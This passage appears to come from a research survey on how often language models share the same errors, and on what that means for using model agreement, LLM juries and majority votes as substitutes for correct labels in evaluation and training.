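Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time in one dataset of 71 models, compared with 33% for random choices. In another dataset, of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for shared origins.

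Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined both aspects in one measure:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models agree, and c_exp is how often they would agree if their errors were independent and evenly spread. The pair of engines that share an error in 5% of positions would have a κ of (0.903 − 0.8125)/(1 − 0.8125) ≈ 0.48. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. κ rose with accuracy, especially among models trained to follow instructions. It was only slightly higher on harder questions.

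Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At 92% accuracy, a pair of them would both be wrong on about 5% of questions, very close to the made-up figure for the engines. When two of them agree, their verdict would be wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent.

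The study converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three leading models provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges, and a panel of ten judges built from smaller models, with a correlation of 0.21, provides as much as 3.5. Hossain and colleagues also tested whether further training on preferences causes the leading models' stronger correlation. In three smaller models, this training slightly lowered the correlation, from 0.174 to 0.153, so the cause remains unknown.

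Some of this correlation may come from errors in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. Suppose two models err independently on 5% of questions with two options, and 3% of the answers in the key are wrong. Each model is then marked wrong 7.7% of the time, and their apparent errors have a correlation of 0.33 although they share no misconception. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed their result for the ten weaker judges. The problem is worse for very accurate models, because faulty labels make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

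Other measurements also have weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1–0.3 for people. But errors can correlate even when no forecaster has made a mistake. If two forecasters correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, their errors are identical on every flip. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on a single small model.

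Models also share errors on open-ended questions, which avoid the problem with letters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models estimated numerical quantities, and their average errors correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. The paper lists similar training text, properties of the questions and errors in the answer key as possible causes. The exact size of the correlations is uncertain, but they appear across so many tasks and measures that it is clearly wrong to assume the models' errors are independent.

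### Agreement in place of a correct label

Correct labels are expensive, and for some questions nobody can supply them. If models make different enough mistakes, their agreement could serve instead. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different developers solved each problem separately. On 500 competition mathematics problems, all four gave the same answer 85% of the time, and 99.5% of those answers were correct. In a programming test, programs that behaved identically on a shared set of inputs passed further tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the panel split. A panel of different models also did better than repeated attempts by one model. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 across one model's attempts and 0.47 across models from different developers.

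Liu gives a formula for the share of questions on which all M models agree on the same wrong answer:

s^M · Π ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j = 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1

where a is the models' average accuracy, ρ the correlation of their errors, and s the probability that a model in error picks the most tempting wrong answer. Take four models with a = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, so that k = 1. The product is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.7 × 0.775 ≈ 3%, the share of questions on which all four fail. If errors always fall on the same answer (s = 1), the panel is unanimous and wrong on all of that 3%. If s is 0.5, this falls to 0.2%. Agreement can thus be reliable even when models find the same questions hard, provided their wrong answers scatter.

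The models' answers vary less on science questions. When Liu's panel was unanimous on GPQA, it was right only 77% of the time. Based on Liu's other figures, that works out to 20 correct answers on 26 unanimous questions, out of 198 in total. The majority answer was right on just 37% of all the questions, so unanimity was informative, but unanimous answers were still wrong too often to be a good substitute for correct labels. Some of the shared mistakes came from a convention that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

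The results for law are worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Imperfect labels can still be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on the answers of weaker ones that had already been trained for the task. Across 15 tasks, the stronger models' average accuracy rose by 7.4 percentage points, about two thirds of the 11.2 points they gained from correct labels. They gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed, as one would expect if the weaker model supplies knowledge that the stronger one lacks. Liu also found that training on the panel's agreed answers gave most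 of the benefit of training on correct ones.

A model can even learn from its own majority answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), this worked about as well as training on correct answers for two sets of mathematics problems. On a third set, the model improved at a similar rate with both methods at first, but kept improving only when trained on correct answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) treats it as unsettled when such training works in general, and examines whether the errors in the reward have a common component. Unlike errors in different directions, which can partly cancel out over many examples, a shared error pushes the model the same way each time.

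Agreement is therefore most trustworthy when answers are definite, wrong answers vary and someone has checked a sample. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate shared errors before relying on a vote. They also found that leading models shared few errors with smaller ones, so a mixed panel of eleven provided more independent evidence than six leading models. However, the three leading models from different companies still gave a more accurate majority vote than the mixed panel.

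Sceptics can reply that a trusted sample is only available where people can already find the right answers. Results from such questions may not carry over to harder ones. The most capable models would have to label the harder questions, and their errors are the most alike. Go engines, for example, agreed about ring-shaped groups for years before anyone had a reason to check. Training two models on the answers they share can also destroy the value of their agreement as evidence, because they will then agree more whether or not those answers were right.

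Contradictions in a model's answers can reveal some errors that comparing it with another model would miss, even when the correct answer is unknown. Fluri and colleagues applied their consistency checks to language models as well as chess engines. They asked GPT-4 to forecast sporting records for a series of years. Records can only improve over time, but the forecasts sometimes got worse in later years, so at least one of them had to be wrong. Comparing GPT-4 with a second model that gave the same forecasts would not have revealed the error.
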